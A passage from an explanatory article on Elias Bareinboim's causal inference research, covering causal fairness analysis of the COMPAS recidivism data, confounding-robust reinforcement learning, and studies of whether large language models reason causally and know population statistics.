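Plečko and Bareinboim return most often to the COMPAS data set, named after a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. In their model, age and sex are associated with race, while juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge lie between race and the outcome. In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), they measured the spurious part of the association between race and the outcome by comparing the actual rate of the outcome among White people with the expected rate if everyone's race were set to White. The actual rate was 2.6 percentage points lower, with age accounting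 for 2.2 of those points and sex for 0.4.

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), the same pair then asked how much accuracy is lost when each part is removed from a prediction. Removing the spurious effect from a COMPAS predictor cut the gap between the groups by 3% and accuracy by about 6%, while removing the indirect effect cut the gap by 5% and accuracy by about 12%. They measured accuracy by how reliably the predictor ranks people who reoffend above people who don't. The direct effect played no significant role in the prediction. In the paper's scenario, a team preparing for a court hearing proposes to remove the direct and spurious effects and keep the indirect one, whose removal would reduce accuracy the most. The court must still decide whether prior offenses are a fair basis for prediction, but it can use the analysis to estimate roughly how much accuracy would be lost under each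 answer.

It also gives a reason to distrust the common remedy of training a predictor until the overall gap is zero. A direct effect of five points against a group and an indirect effect of five points in its favor cancel out, but the direct effect may still be illegal. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that closing the overall gap in training almost never ensures that the separate effects are zero.

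### If the diagram is wrong

The main objection to all this, which Pearl and Bareinboim had already met in the transport theory, is that the answers are only as good as the diagram. If police patrolled some neighborhoods more heavily in the COMPAS example, that would raise both the number of prior offenses on a resident's record and the chance of a new arrest. The model includes no such hidden common cause of W and Y, so its division between direct and indirect effects would be wrong, and the data might not reveal the error. Analysts can also disagree about how to treat a known variable. One who believes that race influences where people live will count neighborhood under the indirect effect, while one who believes that the two are merely associated will count it under the spurious effect. They can therefore report different numbers from the same records.

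The group has responded with methods that require less prior knowledge. One is sensitivity analysis, which Carlos Cinelli, Daniel Kumor, Bareinboim and others developed for linear models in 2019. The analyst works out how strong an omitted common cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, then judges whether one that strong is plausible. Another is to report bounds, as Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim did for counterfactuals in 2022. In the treatment example, an analyst who cannot rule out a hidden common cause would report 25% to 75% instead of a single number. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies bounds to the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race on recidivism scores.

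In 2023, Anand, Ribeiro, Tian and Bareinboim took a third approach, using diagrams whose nodes are clusters of variables. A doctor may know that a patient's history influences the choice of treatment without knowing how forty items in that history influence one another, and a clustered diagram doesn't require those details. The fairness papers already depend on a template of this kind. It sorts every variable into one of four groups (the protected attribute, the outcome, the variables between them, and the variables that go along with the attribute) and omits the arrows within each group. *Fair Enough?* (2023), an outside critical survey of fairness requirements, adopts the template to explain what different fairness measures target.

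Each of these lets people who know less use the method, but each has limits. Bounds can be too wide to act on. A sensitivity analysis ends in a judgement about what is plausible, and a clustered diagram still needs the correct arrows between clusters, as the policing example shows.

### Learning from someone who saw more

Bounds have also become a tool for agents that act. The agent in the 2015 casino work could consult its own inclination, but an agent that learns from records of someone else's choices usually has no such clue. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a doctor who sets doses according to how sensitive a patient seems, when nobody records that impression. Software that learns from the records will wrongly attribute to the dose results that came from the patient.

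*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) modifies the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the long-run score each action will bring. The modified version searches for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all the environments that could have produced the recordings.

A one-step example shows why this changes the choice. Suppose an expert played move A in 20% of games and won 90% of those, and played move B in the other 80% and won half. An agent trained the ordinary way would choose A because it won more often. But the expert may have played A only in positions where some unrecorded factor made it a winning move. If A loses in all other positions, always playing it would win only 0.2 × 90% = 18% of games. Always playing B would win at least 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so the cautious agent plays B.

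Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on confounded versions of twelve Atari video games. It consistently beat standard DQN in every game where hidden confounders were present and the player who produced the data saw different inputs from the learner. The method was designed for these conditions, and the tests were simulated. An agent that prepares for the worst will also pass up a good move whenever the expert's success with it was genuine but rare. The survey's own simulations instead used a measured stand-in for the hidden factor, and even a noisy one helped. This avoids some of the caution but requires that such a stand-in has been recorded. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a further paper by Li, Zhang and Bareinboim on learning from recorded data.

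Bareinboim also received his two young-investigator awards at Columbia for causal reinforcement learning, $510,000 from the Office of Naval Research in 2022 and $500,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 2023. His largest grant, $1.67 million, is his one-third share of the funding for a joint NSF project on the causal foundations of decision-making and learning, which runs from October 2023 to September 2028.

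## Present role and public argument for causal AI

In late 2026 Bareinboim still directs the CausalAI Laboratory at Columbia. He has been editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Causal Inference* since 2023. AUAI's *Keynote Speakers* page describes it as the first journal dedicated to causal inference. Its first issue, in 2013, carried his and Pearl's full account of the transport algorithm. He is also an action editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, where he manages the peer review of submitted papers.

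The association AAAI elected Bareinboim a Fellow in 2026, one of twelve that year. He had won its conference's paper award in 2014. Members nominate candidates, who usually have at least ten years of significant work, and a committee of nine Fellows chooses among them. His citation is for contributions to the "foundations of the modern theory of causal artificial intelligence" and to its applications.

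Sources differ on Bareinboim's academic rank. A 2026 biography from the CausalAI Laboratory lists him as a professor, but his home page and Columbia University's faculty page both listed him as an associate professor in June 2026, as did the biography for his July talk, *Towards Causal Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Columbia does not appear to have announced a promotion since he received tenure in 2022, so "professor" may just be the general term for a faculty member.

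Bareinboim first taught causal inference as an instructor in 2013, when he was a doctoral student and co-taught a UCLA graduate course with Pearl and Jin Tian. His May 2025 CV lists two regular graduate courses at Columbia: Causal Inference I, which he had taught six times since 2020, and Causal Inference II, which he had taught four times. In fall 2023 he also taught a graduate course called Causal Trustworthy AI.

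### Why he thinks AI needs causal knowledge

For his keynote at the 2025 UAI conference, Bareinboim promised a "critical appraisal" of the view that highly general AI is close, which he said a significant portion of AI scientists and engineers hold. On his home page, he writes that the ability to learn and use causal information is "crucial for developing more general AI". He expects an intelligent system to reason about causes and explain itself, make precise decisions from few samples, generalize to changed conditions, simulate the world in a causally consistent way, and learn which variables and causal links matter. Bareinboim (2026) gave the same list in *Towards Causal AI*, a September talk. He is writing a textbook that develops the argument and has put a draft online. He called the book forthcoming in June 2025 and again in the September talk.

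*One Thing Leads to Another* (Hutson, 2021), a feature for Columbia Engineering, described the kind of error that worries researchers in this field. An algorithm trained on hospital records found that pneumonia patients did better if they also had asthma, so it recommended that the hospital not admit those with asthma. They did better because they received extra care. The prediction was accurate as long as that care continued, but the records did not show how these patients would fare if the hospital sent them home without it.

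The same example shows why Bareinboim connects causes with generalization. The association between asthma and survival could disappear at a second hospital that gives asthma patients no extra care, even if the disease and the patients are the same. An algorithm that had learned only the association would not flag this. Bareinboim's transport theory addresses the problem, and Hutson extended it to machines with the example of a robot that can navigate a California desert. Its builders might use the theory to determine whether the robot will also function on Mars, or whether they need to run more experiments first.

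A system that learns to make decisions by watching someone else may not see the information that person uses. In a driving simulation by Bareinboim and his students, the learner watched from a drone's viewpoint as an expert drove behind another car. The expert braked in response to the front car's taillights, which the learner could not see from above, so the braking looked erratic. Their method searches for other information that can replace what is missing, and in this case the speeds of the two cars were enough.

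Bareinboim's argument about explanation and fairness rests on his work with Plečko, which divides a gap between groups into the parts due to different causal paths. Image editing is the clearest example of why simulations need to be causally consistent. If someone edits a photograph of a dry street to show rain, the pavement should become wet and the buildings should stay where they are, so the software needs to represent what rain affects. Bareinboim's group has worked on images for several years, and in May 2026 it released CoBe, a benchmark for counterfactual editing of text.

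Bareinboim also argues on his home page that causality "should form the basis of the discipline of data science", because researchers need it to make credible claims from biased and mixed collections of data.

These cases make it plausible that a system without causal information will sometimes fail badly, but they don't settle how the system must get that information or what form it must take. A programmer could supply an explicit diagram, or a large network might pick up the relevant facts in training and store them in a form nobody can read. A neural network can represent a causal model, as his own work with Xia, Lee and Bengio showed, but observations alone would not lead it to the right one.

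### What changes when the data are text

Pearl, whose hierarchy underlies this argument, has changed his mind about how it applies to AI. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and the science writer Dana Mackenzie placed the AI programs of the day on the lowest level, seeing. In 2023, Pearl told Mackenzie in *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and that text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

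The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, but it applies to a learner that has only observations, and a language model has more. A program given only records of who had asthma and who survived cannot determine whether asthma protects people from pneumonia. Suppose a second program is also given a doctor's note that asthma patients go straight to intensive care. The note supplies the kind of assumption that an analyst would otherwise draw as an arrow in a causal diagram. As Pearl put it in *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI* (Communications of the ACM), language models learn from texts "written by authors who already have causal models of the world."

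So the theorem alone cannot show that current AI lacks causal understanding. That also depends on how well models use their training text, which has to be tested. Emre Kiciman of Microsoft Research and colleagues found that language models produced correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks and 86% on harder ones about events. Kiciman and his co-author Amit Sharma discussed the study on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* in 2023. Communications of the ACM judged the scores too low for critical uses, but the models tested are now several generations old, so the scores are poor evidence of any limit on the models of late 2026.

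Illya Shpitser, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that a language model's answer often seems convincing because the model has "read" a lot about the subject. If the texts already contain the answer, a high score on such tests doesn't show whether the model is recalling it or reasoning in a way that would also work for a new drug or an unfamiliar machine. Recall is enough for a user whose question somebody has already answered, but Bareinboim's concern with changed conditions is mostly about questions that have no existing answer.

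Many AI systems also act. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again has performed an intervention, and the result is data from the second level of the hierarchy. The theorem then limits only what the agent can conclude about counterfactuals. Bareinboim has little ground to object, since his own research on reinforcement learning is about agents that learn by acting. But in his casino example, experimenting did not help the standard algorithms because they never recorded the gambler's inclination. An agent that understood the problem would know to record it. The mathematics does not settle whether the agent would need Bareinboim's formal methods to understand this or could learn it by reading about cases like the casino.

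Language models may help with the weakest point of Bareinboim's program, which is that somebody has to draw the diagram. Kiciman said that they capture a lot of domain knowledge that researchers can use in causal analysis, and that letting a model do the obvious parts had halved the time needed to design a good analysis. People still have to check the result. Pearl described a similar division of labor, in which causal inference determines what to estimate and machine learning finds the best estimate from the data. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, a Chinese philosophical article, Wu and Yu reached a compatible conclusion, that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that equipping an agent with a causal inference engine is still a valuable idea. This case for causal methods is more modest than the claim that general AI depends on them, and much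 easier to defend.

### Do language models know the statistics?

Bareinboim's most direct test of language models concerns the lowest level, where one might expect them to be strongest. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the models can accurately report how common things are in the US population. Bareinboim was the senior member of the Columbia group, which included his doctoral student Shreyas Havaldar. Patrik Okanović and Torsten Hoefler contributed from ETH Zurich. The paper gives the example of a tired 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has a body mass index of 29, and asks a chatbot for her baseline probability of having diabetes. Answering her requires no causal reasoning, only the diabetes rate among people like her.

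They built 169 tasks from ten US data sets, including the census bureau's American Community Survey, health and drug-use surveys, and FBI arrest statistics. In 75 tasks, an outcome varies with one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 involve yes-or-no outcomes that vary with two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

The researchers questioned the models in two ways. First, they asked whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, offered "yes" and "no" as answers, and read off the probability the model gave each. If "yes" gets 0.01 and "no" gets 0.03, the model's implied rate is 25%. Second, they asked for the probability directly and had the model choose from a list of five-point ranges, plus exactly 0% and exactly 100%.

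They scored the answers with

score = 100 × max(1 − D(model)/D(baseline), 0),

where D is the average distance from the true rates. The baseline for yes-or-no questions is either a 50% guess for everyone or a flat answer of 0% or 100%, whichever of these is closer to the truth. A score of 100 means that the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's.

With yes-or-no questions, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) averaged 22 on the tasks with one characteristic and 17 on the tasks with more. Direct questions raised these scores to 41 and 33. The large difference suggests that yes-or-no questions understate the knowledge stored in the models. A model may put nearly all its probability on "no" because most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana, even if it could state the actual rate when asked directly.

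OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on the study's 63 tasks. But simply giving the national average for each outcome as the answer for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues write that if this baseline were set to zero, every model they examined would score close to 0. They conclude that the models lack robust knowledge of real-world distributions.

The scoring makes that conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is. Suppose 5% of the young and 15% of the old have a disease, and the two groups are equally large. The best crude baseline predicts 0% for everyone and is wrong by 10 points on average. A model that predicts 10% for everyone is wrong by 5 points and scores 50. A model that predicts 15% for the young and 25% for the old is wrong by 10 points and scores 0, even though it gets the difference between the groups exactly right. A patient asking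 about her own risk would still get a bad answer from it. A low score therefore shows that a model's rates are wrong, but the model may still capture how they vary between groups.

Fine-tuning the models on samples from the surveys brought only limited gains. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. Because scores cannot go below 0, small improvements on these tasks may have gone unseen. The researchers did not test an agent that downloads the survey and calculates the rates, as a statistician would.

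Their main results cover seven open models, from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Phi families, and the two from OpenAI. They tested no Claude or Gemini models, and nothing as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. They acknowledge that they evaluated a limited number of models, that all the data describe the United States, and that the tasks with several characteristics come from only four data sets. There were also too few of those tasks to show clearly whether performance falls as characteristics are added, as statistical theory predicts.

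Plečko and colleagues argue from the scores that even a model with a correct causal diagram can give wrong answers about interventions if its information about the population is wrong. Suppose a treatment raises recovery by 25 points among people with diabetes and by 5 points among everyone else. If 10% of the population has diabetes, the average gain is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 points. A model that uses 30% instead will get 11 points, even if its causal reasoning is correct.

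That holds for a model that must calculate the effect from its own statistics. But a model that has read that a trial in the same population had an average gain of 7 points can give the right answer without knowing how many people have diabetes. According to the paper's abstract, the poor scores nevertheless imply that the models' knowledge of interventions and counterfactuals is limited too. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that there is no guarantee, and the researchers left the models' causal knowledge itself for future work.
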